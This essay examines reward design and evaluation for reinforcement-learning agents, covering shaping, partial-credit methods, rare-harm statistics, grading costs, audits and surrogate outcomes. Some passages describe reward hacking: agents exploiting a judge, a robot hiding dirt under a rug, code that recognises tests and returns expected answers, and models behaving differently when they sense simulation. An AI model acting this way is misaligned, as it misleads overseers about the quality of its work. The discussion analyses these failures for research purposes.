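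The ideal potential for a situation is the best return the agent can still achieve from it. With that potential, the agent could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. Nobody knows this value exactly for a hard task, but people and models can estimate it. An overseer's far-sighted approval can work as this kind of shaping.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help with the wasted groups in GRPO if the algorithm scores each attempt by its total reward. The bonuses cancel within each attempt, so 16 failures from the same start still receive identical totals. The bonuses are more useful to algorithms that learn from each step's reward and an estimate of later rewards. To rank failed attempts, a designer has to reward partial progress with bonuses that don't cancel, and the theorem no longer applies to those.

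### Rewards by trial and error

Most designers seem to find their bonuses by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had used it for their most recent reward function. Their study of 30 people in the food-and-water world shows that trial and error can go wrong even in a task simple enough for the researchers to compute the best policy.

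The world is a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. On average they tried about four reward functions. Those whose trained agents ranked in the top ten earned an extra $10.

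The share of submitted rewards whose best policy missed the top score rose from 17% when the food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid to 53% when they were in opposite corners. When the walk between corners is long, an agent can collect more reward by staying where it is, so a reward that looks right in the easy layout can fail in the hard one.

Booth and colleagues blame most of these failures on ranking situations without considering how the rewards add up, which they heard 83% of participants do. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and only 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, but an agent that stays at the water for 200 steps can collect up to 60 from the smaller reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of those who did explained aloud why a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, but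 still submitted a reward function that made the agent stay in that state in the hard layout.

The study also found that participants had overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or one group of settings at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all the rewards these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With one participant's discarded reward, the agent spent an average of 28 steps per training episode not hungry, compared with 0.2 with the submitted reward.

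The test replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings, so a submitted reward may have worked well in the setup its author used. The result is therefore stronger evidence that tuned rewards transfer badly than that the participants chose badly. In a larger computer experiment that supports this reading, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and once at 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. With one reward function, the agent stayed fed for about 47 steps per episode when γ was 0.8 and about 6 when it was 0.99.

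These results all come from one toy world, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Professional teams have more time and experience, but they also work on tasks where no one can compute the best policy, so a reward with the wrong optimum is harder to notice.

### Partial credit for language-model agents

Two methods published in 2026 derive their bonuses from the structure of the task, so the designer does not have to assign a value to each situation. The first is progressive point matching, described by Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. It breaks one worked solution for each problem into intermediate results called reasoning points. In a mathematical proof, a point might be a lemma, which the model can use later regardless of how it proved it. After each segment of the model's work, a program or a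 judge model counts the points reached so far, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count.

These rewards telescope too, and an attempt's total is the number of points it has reached. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets a failed attempt keep this total, so 16 failures can receive 16 different scores. Without a further rule, it would penalize a model that found a shorter route to the answer, because the model would get no credit for the points it skipped. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it. Since every point leads to the final answer, a correct answer earns all n points by any route, and a wrong answer earns fewer. So if some policy always succeeds, the best policies under this reward are the ones that always succeed, just as they are under a pass-or-fail reward.

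The proof assumes that the model can learn a policy that always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can't, and that the task has ten points. One policy solves the task half the time and otherwise reaches two points, for an average of 6. Another always reaches nine points but never solves the task. A pass-or-fail reward favours the first policy, while progressive point matching favours the second.

Fu and colleagues also claim that the method's advantage grows exponentially with the length of the task. They compare the ratio of signal (the average training update) to noise (its random variation). If an attempt succeeds with probability P, a pass-or-fail reward has an average of P and a typical variation of about √P, so the ratio is about √P. Averaging over N attempts improves it by a factor of √N. If a task has n points and the model reaches each one with probability p once the earlier ones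 are in place, P is pⁿ. With p at 0.9, a task with 100 points therefore takes about 194 times as many attempts as one with 50 to reach the same ratio.

If the reward is the number of points a whole attempt reaches, the ratio falls only as 1/√n, so a task twice as long requires twice as many attempts. If each segment is credited separately, the ratio grows as √n when the points are independent, because a longer attempt supplies more separate pieces of evidence, and stays about constant when each point depends on the one before.

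The experimental results match the theory on long, artificial tasks. On generated arithmetic problems with 16 links between the given facts and the answer, a small model solved 41.5% after training with segment-level credit and 8.4% after training on pass or fail. With 24 links, the figures were 19.1% and 9.1%. With 8 links, pass-or-fail training did slightly better, at 68.4% against 65.2%. Rewarding each segment for logical consistency, whether or not it made progress, gave only 32.9% on the 8-link problems.

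Results on competition mathematics were less consistent. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the model scored 53.5% with progressive point matching and 56.0% with ordinary GRPO. On HMMT, another contest, it did better with progressive point matching, scoring 37.9% against 35.4%. The method looked better on problems chosen because the model had failed all 16 attempts at each. A pass-or-fail reward gives almost no signal on such problems.

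On those problems, Fu and colleagues limited the length of the model's answers during training, then tested it with a higher limit of 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The model trained with a limit of 4,000 did better than the one trained with 8,000. They suspect that the 8,000-token model learned to guess early to finish within the limit. The 4,000-token model could never finish during training, so all its reward came from intermediate points. For hard tasks, rewarding only progress may sometimes teach better habits than also rewarding a final answer. But outside puzzles with checkable steps, the method relies on a judge model to count the intermediate points, and training can exploit the judge's mistakes.

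In the second method, BEACON, Wang and colleagues divide each attempt wherever software detects that the agent has completed a milestone, such as picking up an object or heating it. Every action leading to a completed milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step separating the action from the milestone. The algorithm compares these actions only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a mistake later in the chore does not count against them in this comparison. It adds this comparison to the usual one between whole attempts.

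On long ALFWorld chores, whose shortest solutions take more than seven steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 92.9% of the time after training with BEACON and 53.5% after training with GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 90.0% and 64.7%. Much of the gain comes simply from crediting steps separately, because GiGPO, an earlier method that also does this, reached about 79% with both models. Success means finishing the chore, so the agents did not just learn to reach milestones. On ScienceWorld, where agents carry out virtual experiments, the smaller model's success rate rose from 21.1% to 45.3%.

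BEACON's bonus does not have the potential-based form, so there is no proof that finishing the chore remains the best policy, although comparing whole attempts favours finishing it. The bonus also needs milestones, such as heating a potato in a chore that calls for a hot one. No event in a library's code marks progress towards two years of easy maintenance. For tasks without milestones, Jiang and colleagues instead credit actions similar in meaning to those in successful attempts, but this method still needs some successes for comparison.

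### The rule of three

Partial credit works because an agent passes through recognizable stages on its way to success. Rare harms often have no stages that a designer can safely reward or penalize, and even their frequency is hard to measure. After a long run with no accidents, the designer can conclude only that accidents are not very common.

How rare they must be depends on the length of the run. Suppose a harm happens with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

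(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a harm, a designer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a harm. The rule gives only an upper limit on the rate, which could be anything down to zero.

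In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to the blog Driverless Future, the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That would raise the distance to 291 million miles.

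These figures assume that the fleet has no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without one, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would need ten times that distance to reach the same precision.

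### What the driverless mileage shows so far

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a large difference in safety would be hard to see. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The company added 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, it would need another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

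More frequent events already give much clearer results. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, which implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 against an expected 58. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if chance is the only source of error.

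The company produced these figures itself, using its own estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets. It raises the human count of injury crashes by 32% because people do not report every minor collision, but the reduction would be above 70% even without this correction. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made their own comparison over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that they found 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of all crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

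Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection is about why the cars crash less, and doesn't dispute that they do. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries is less secure, because it assumes that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents deadly ones. Medical trials make a similar assumption when they use blood pressure to stand in for rare deaths. A car could be very good at avoiding low-speed collisions and still misjudge an unusual situation at high speed.

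### Near misses and staged tests

Designers can get more data by counting near misses. Kalra and Paddock describe how test drivers take control when a failure seems imminent, and developers then work out what the car would have done without them. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 would have ended in a death. If a fleet had 100 near misses in 10 million miles, developers could estimate a rate of one death per 100 million miles without waiting for anyone to die.

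This estimate depends on the ratio of 1,000 to 1, which comes from past cases and can change when a system is trained on near misses. If the reward penalizes coming within a metre of another vehicle, a car may learn to brake so sharply to keep its distance from the vehicle in front that drivers behind run into it, and it would then have more crashes even though it had fewer near misses.

Developers can stage dangerous situations that are rare on the road. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in 10 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles to encounter 300 such cases, but a developer could stage 300 in a few days with a dummy on a test track or in a simulator. If the car avoids a collision in all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate per case, or one failure per billion miles from this cause. Waymo (2023) cites collision-avoidance tests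 and reconstructions of fatal crashes alongside its road mileage.

The developer estimates the total rate of harm by multiplying each situation's frequency by the failure rate in it and adding up the results. The estimate omits any situation missing from the list, however deadly. Reconstructions of past crashes cover the ways human drivers fail, but a driverless car may fail in other ways. Road miles include situations nobody thought of, so staged tests can supplement them but not replace them.

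### Harms missing from training

Rare events are even harder to train on than to measure. Suppose the library agent has a habit of copying configuration files into its changes, and in one job out of 100,000 this publishes a password. In 10,000 training episodes, there is a 90% chance that no password leaks. If none leaks, the algorithm never applies the penalty, and the agent learns exactly what it would have learned without one, whether the designer set it at 1,000 or 1,000,000. If copying the files saves time, the agent is rewarded for the habit and does it more often. The clean record is weak reassurance, because it only shows that the leak rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

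If a leak occurs, a huge penalty applies to the whole episode, even though most of its steps had nothing to do with the password. A language model may also have learned from its pretraining text that publishing passwords is bad, and avoid doing so without any penalty. But if working carefully is slower, further training can gradually remove that caution.

The designer could plant passwords in 1% of the training jobs. The agent would then face about 100 risky cases in 10,000 episodes, enough to learn from. But it would meet them 1,000 times more often than in real use, which could make it overcautious. Or it might learn to recognize the planted passwords and be careful only with those, much as Cassano says models sometimes behave differently in simulated environments.

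Another option is to penalize the habit of copying configuration files instead of the rare leak it causes. A reviewer who understands why the habit is dangerous can mark it down every time, so the agent learns from common events instead of waiting for a rare one. But the reviewer has to predict which habits lead to harm, and someone has to pay for the hours spent reading the agent's work.

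## The price of evaluation: many cheap judgments or a few good ones

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked experienced professionals to grade AI models' attempts at ordinary office tasks from 44 occupations. On a set of 220 tasks, grading an attempt took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361. If a developer trained a model on 1,000 tasks like these, with 16 attempts at each, grading the attempts from one pass through the tasks would cost nearly $1.4 million and take one full-time grader 14 years.

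Checking also uses up most of the time and money that the models save. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than the professionals. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time and cost of having an expert review each attempt and redo the task if the attempt fell short, they estimated that using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper.

Judging the work at least took less time than doing it. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks, and their approach to training depends on it. The assumption can fail when the agent knows something the judge does not. For example, an agent can make a derivative picture by copying one original, but a judge would have to compare the picture with every other picture in existence to rule out copying. Judging is easier if the agent has to show the judge which pictures it looked at.

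### When a biased measure is good enough

A designer who can't afford to judge everything properly can buy a few accurate evaluations or many cheap ones. Take the library agent again, and let the designer estimate how often the maintainers of a project would accept its changes. The budget is B, a true evaluation costs c_T and a proxy evaluation costs c_P. The budget pays for B/c_T true evaluations or B/c_P proxy evaluations, and the random error of an average, squared, shrinks in proportion to the number of evaluations. The expected squared errors are

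true measure: s_T²c_T/B

proxy: b² + s_P²c_P/B

where s_T² and s_P² are the variances of single evaluations and b is the bias, the difference between the proxy's long-run average and the true one. The proxy is the better buy when

b² < (s_T²c_T − s_P²c_P)/B

Suppose a maintainer's careful review costs $200, a run of the tests costs $0.10, and each gives a yes-or-no result with a variance of 0.25, the maximum, which occurs when the two answers are equally likely. With $10,000, the designer can buy 50 reviews, whose average will typically be off by √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The same amount buys 100,000 test runs, which leave a random error of under 0.2 points, so the tests are better if their bias is below about 7 points. With $1 million, the designer can buy 5,000 reviews and reduce the typical error to 0.7 points, so the tests are better only if their bias is below about 0.7 points.

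A larger budget favours the true measure because more evaluations reduce random error but not bias. For a proxy with a bias of 5 points, the break-even budget at these prices is about $20,000.

Choosing between two policies is less demanding, because only the difference in bias between them matters. If the tests overrate two versions of the agent by 20 points each, they still rank the versions correctly. A designer who splits $10,000 evenly between the versions gets 25 reviews of each, and the difference between their average scores has a typical error of 14 points. The tests are then the better guide if their bias differs by less than 14 points between versions. Training depends on comparisons between attempts, so a proxy can be useful for training even when its absolute scores are far off.

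The formula assumes that the bias stays fixed, but training tends to change it by making the agent do more of whatever the proxy overrates. It also assumes that the designer knows the bias, which only true evaluations can reveal.

### Learning the reward from a few judgments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early example of this problem, a robot that cleans an office. The designer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training episode, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on entering the room or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can satisfy both by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

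The paper proposes studying such cases as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well in all of them. Those episodes may be chosen at random, or the agent may request the rewards it expects to learn most from. The simplest agent ignores every episode in which it doesn't see the reward, so it learns very slowly. A better agent would learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward and when they can be trusted. The cleaning robot might find that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that visible dirt is easier to check and still useful.

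*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests that occasional true rewards could encourage honesty. When a cleaning robot hides dirt under the rug, the user's reaction becomes a worse predictor of the detailed inspection's result, so a robot that relies on that reaction to learn would make its own learning harder. But this works only if the inspection includes looking under the rug. Otherwise, the robot learns from the true reward that hiding dirt is fine.

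Most later work has followed one of the paper's suggestions, which is to train a second model to predict the reward. Leike and colleagues call this reward modeling, and they cite work by Christiano and others from 2017 that learned from people's preferences between stretches of an agent's behavior. In the usual form of this method, a person sees two attempts and picks the better one. The reward model gives each attempt a score, and the training procedure adjusts the scores so that they predict the person's choices:

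probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model gives attempt A a score of 2 and attempt B a score of 1, it predicts that the person will prefer A 73% of the time. Once trained, it can score attempts that no person has seen. At $2 each, 5,000 comparisons would cost $10,000, and scoring another million attempts would take only computing time. Leike and colleagues consider this kind of saving essential because reinforcement learning needs far more experience than a person could judge. In exchange, the designer accepts any mistakes the model makes on attempts unlike those in the comparisons.

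Developers have since replaced some of the human judgments too. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Anthropic had a model give feedback according to principles people had written, and trained its reward model on that feedback.

Another way to save money is to pay for expert judgment once per task instead of once per attempt. According to the company blog Hyrax (2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source software spent over 40 hours per task writing down their standards for the coding benchmark FrontierCode. At $100 an hour, this would cost more than $4,000 per task, or about $4 per attempt over 1,000 attempts, plus the cost of applying the criteria. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this expense by generating the criteria automatically, and uses them to reward agents that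 try to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

### Expert verdicts and an automated grader

GDPval allows a direct comparison between costly and cheap judgments of the same work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied their own solutions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared these solutions with the models' attempts without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, sampled each three times per task and had three experts grade every sample. At $86 per grading, the 1,980 gradings for each model would cost up to $170,000, though experts presumably worked faster on tasks they had graded before.

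OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement on this measure, so the experts are about 21 points better than chance and the grader about 16, which makes the 5-point gap more significant than it looks. The experts' low agreement also means that a single $86 verdict is noisy, so a designer who wants a reliable judgment of one piece of work has to pay for several.

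A grader's rate of agreement with experts does not measure its bias. A grader could disagree with experts a third of the time and still get a model's average score right if its errors in the two directions cancelled out. Patwardhan and colleagues found reason to doubt that they do. The grader matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to prefer their own output. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models, but the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models. A developer who trained a model against such a grader might reward it partly for resembling the grader.

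The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI offers it to outside researchers because expert grading is expensive, but does not consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Running tests on code takes less effort than having a maintainer review it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small preliminary comparison of the two. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its changes and found that none could be merged as written, including the four that had passed the tests. They estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the developers had spent on the original tasks.

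For its larger study in 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of these. METR took this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviews were and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

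Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. When a proxy's bias is that large, the true measure is better under the budget formula with three or more reviews, however many times the designer runs the tests. METR found a similar overstatement when it estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this length was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, though METR considers these estimates less stable.

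The bias also varied between projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a designer who measured the bias on scikit-learn and subtracted it from the pytest results would still overrate the agent by about 25 points. The gap widened by 9.6 points a year across all five models, but METR found no reliable trend among those that were the best available at release, so it is unclear whether the gap grows as models improve.

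In METR's reviews, unlike ordinary ones, the maintainers could not run the tests themselves. METR also told them to ignore whether a change came with new tests, which made acceptance easier. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality.

Figures from everyday practice look much better for the agents. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the agent-written changes it studied, all of them meant to reorganize existing code. But a merge is weaker evidence than a careful review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written changes to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other AI agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment,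 but *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only one in nine agent-written fixes for slow software included a test of whether the software had become faster. A designer who rewarded merges would in many cases be rewarding another quick judgment.

Maintainers seem to trust passing tests less when an AI wrote the code. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's addition to a test suite without further explanation if it passed the automated checks, compared with 61.5% for an AI's. The question about AI always came second and was worded differently, which may have exaggerated the difference. This distrust is unlikely to explain much of METR's result, because the maintainers in that study did not know who wrote the code, although some may have guessed.

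### When the true check is an experiment

In biology, a proper evaluation often requires a laboratory. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory, had GPT-5 look for cheaper mixtures of ingredients for making proteins outside living cells. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, and ManufacturingTomorrow reports that it ran them in six rounds. Automation gave GPT-5 about 6,000 results per round, but only about one round a month. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein ended up 40% below the previous best result.

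GPT-5 read the data from earlier rounds before designing the next ones, but it was not trained on that data. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* does use laboratory measurements as a training signal, for models that design proteins. In five protein families, the trained models produced better variants than the same kind of model had before this training.

Other researchers train on predictions because experiments are slow. The model *rbio1* learned to reason about biology from rewards produced by existing biological models, without new experiments. Even predictions can take too long. The standard computer methods for evaluating a protein design take minutes to hours per design, according to *ProteinZero* (2025), which replaced them with faster approximations. Predicting a protein's structure became 26 to 87 times faster and estimating its stability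 236 to 760 times faster, which cut training from months to days. The reward then approximates a slower prediction of what an experiment would show.

### Spending a few true evaluations on audits

Designers don't have to choose one measure for everything. They can score many results with the proxy, pick some at random and have experts judge those as well. The audited results show how far the proxy is off on average, and the designer corrects for it:

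estimate = average proxy score + average of (true score − proxy score) in the audit

Because the audit is a random sample, this removes the bias on average, however large it is. With N proxy scores and n audits, the expected squared error is approximately

s_P²/N + s_D²/n

where s_D² is the variance of the difference between the two scores for the same result.

Suppose that 8% of the library agent's changes pass the tests but would fail a maintainer's review, and 2% fail the tests but would pass the review. The tests then have a bias of 6 points, and s_D² is about 0.096. At the earlier prices, $10,000 buys 48 audits and 4,000 test runs. This split is close to the best one, and it still gives 96% of the money to the reviewers. The corrected estimate has a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 6 points for the tests alone and 7.1 for 50 reviews alone.

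The correction works this well because the two measures agree on 90% of changes. If they disagreed on more than about a quarter, s_D² would exceed 0.25 and the designer would do better to ignore the tests, or at least give them less weight. With the best weight, the proxy reduces the squared error by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with the true score. If GDPval's verdicts were all wins or losses, each equally likely, 65.7% agreement would mean a correlation of 0.31, so the automated grader would reduce the squared error by only about 10%. A second expert in the grader's place would reduce it by about 17%. These reductions are small largely because single expert verdicts contain noise that no grader can predict.

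Correcting an average is easier than correcting the reward for each episode. A designer could audit a random 1% of episodes and multiply each correction by 100 to account for the unaudited 99%. A hack that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true measure would then get a reward of 1 in each unaudited episode and −99 in each audited one. Its average reward would be 0, matching the true measure, but such rare, large penalties make training noisy. Retraining the reward model on the audited episodes is usually more practical, so that it also lowers the scores of similar unaudited episodes.

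An experiment in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) shows how much a proxy can add to a small number of true evaluations. The task was to design fluorescent proteins, with a computer program called the oracle standing in for the laboratory. In each round, a proxy model supplied the training rewards and selected the most promising designs. The oracle evaluated those designs, and the researchers used the results to improve the proxy. The final designs scored 1.00 on average, compared with 0.41 when the oracle supplied the rewards directly under the same limit on its use, and 1.07 when its use was unlimited.

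Most of the benefit of unlimited true evaluations was available at a small part of the cost, although the designs were less varied. The comparison did not include a proxy that was never updated, so we can't tell how much the audits contributed. A real laboratory would also make measurement errors.

Auditing the highest-scoring results, as in this experiment, is a good way to find the mistakes that training is about to exploit. But it estimates the proxy's average bias poorly, because that requires a random sample. A designer with money for both can split the audits between them. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies how to choose which rewards to obtain when feedback is limited.

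Audits also become outdated as training changes the agent. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen high-scoring episodes and find no hacks, then by the rule of three, the rate of hacking among such episodes is below 5%. At $200 a review, this costs $12,000, and the designer has to pay again once the policy has changed substantially. Small biases are far more expensive to rule out. For the library agent, measuring the tests' bias with a standard error of 0.7 points would take about 1,900 audits and cost nearly $390,000.

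## When a short-run measure can stand in for the outcome

An audit requires a true evaluation that the designer can obtain now. When the outcome is years away, no one can provide that evaluation, so the designer has to judge a proxy by past cases whose outcomes are already known. Medical researchers and economists face the same problem with new drugs and job-training programmes, and they have worked out when short-run measurements can be used to estimate a long-run effect correctly.

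### The surrogate index

The designer of the library agent wants to know whether a new coding style reduces upkeep over two years. They have records of thousands of past changes. Each record contains some early measurements, such as the number of bug reports in the first month, and the hours of upkeep that followed. Let S stand for the early measurements, X for facts known beforehand, such as the library's size, and Y for the outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome among past cases with the same S and X:

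index = E[Y | S, X], estimated from past cases

The designer can now run a one-month experiment in which the agent uses the new style on randomly chosen libraries and the old style on the rest. Suppose past changes with no early bug reports needed 20 hours of upkeep on average, and changes with three reports needed 50. If the new style leads to no reports 70% of the time and three reports otherwise, its average index is 29 hours. If the old style leads to each result half the time, its average is 35 hours. The designer therefore estimates that the new style saves 6 hours per change, and has this estimate 23 months before anyone can measure the saving.

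Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, set out three assumptions that together make such an estimate correct. The first, unconfounded treatment, is that nothing apart from the known facts X affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Random assignment ensures this. If the agent instead picked the style and used the new one mostly on well-written libraries, the new style would get credit for the libraries' quality.

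The second assumption, surrogacy, is that once we know S and X, knowing which action the agent took doesn't help us predict Y any better. This holds most naturally when the action affects the outcome only through the things S measures. It fails if the new style produces few early bugs but code that nobody can understand a year later. The designer can't test surrogacy directly, because the experiment ends before the outcome arrives. Adding measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, since each one may capture another way the action affects the outcome.

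Comparability, the third assumption, requires that the same early measurements predict the same outcomes in the new data as in the old. Yang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper where only dedicated subscribers read certain kinds of article, so reading them predicts that a subscriber will stay. If the newspaper persuades less dedicated subscribers to read those articles, predictions based on the old data will overestimate how likely they are to stay.

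If a designer only wants to pick the better action, the index can get the size of the differences between actions wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that it still leads to the best choice whenever it gets the sign of each difference right. When it gets a sign wrong, the loss is the true difference between the chosen action and the best one, so choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions loses little.

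### The surrogate paradox

A short-run measure can predict the outcome perfectly in past cases and still give the wrong sign for a new action. Let the outcome be

Y = 0.5S − A

where A is 1 if the agent takes a certain new action and 0 otherwise. Nobody took this action in the past, so in the old data Y is always exactly half of S. Now the agent takes the action, and it raises S by 1. The index predicts that Y will rise by 0.5. But the action also lowers Y by 1 directly, so Y falls by 0.5. Statisticians call a reversal like this the surrogate paradox.

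For the library agent, S could be the number of tests that pass, and the new action could be writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Collecting more old records would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, point out that a direct effect of this kind cannot be estimated from such data, because the action and the outcome never appear together in it.

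The estimated effect on the outcome can also have the wrong sign when the action affects the outcome only through S. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a video-streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing, so past data exaggerate how much extra viewing helps to keep subscribers.

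In a more extreme case, 80% of subscribers will stay whatever happens and 20% are thinking of leaving. A change to the service makes the first group watch two more hours a week. It makes the second group watch one hour less and lowers the share of that group who stay by 5 percentage points. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours a week, but the share of all subscribers who stay falls by one percentage point.

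Companies that run many experiments can correct for differences in users' free time by comparing results across experiments instead of comparing users. Random assignment gives both groups in an experiment about the same amount of free time. If the changes that raised viewing in past experiments also raised retention, the extra viewing was probably the reason. The results can still mislead, because a group that by chance contains more keen viewers will score high on both measures even if the change did nothing. Bibaut and colleagues deal with this by splitting each experiment at random and comparing viewing in one part with retention in another.

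This method has its own assumption. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) illustrates it with a model in which the hidden cause and the short-run measure contribute separately to the outcome. Free time could plausibly fit that model, but the example with loyal and wavering subscribers doesn't, because an hour of viewing affects the outcome for only one of the groups.

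Hung and Chen instead use indirect measurements of the hidden cause. In a job-training programme, for instance, earlier test scores can stand in for ability. When they applied this method to Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. They still must assume that the programme has no direct effect on the outcome.

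### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. According to the case report *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, American regulators had approved flecainide for a different rhythm disorder two years earlier, and safety data had linked the drug to dangerous heart rhythms.

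The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients who took them died. Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Two thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, the cause of death the drugs were meant to prevent. The researchers stopped both drugs in 1989 and continued with a third, ethmozine, but ended that part of the trial early too because of higher mortality.

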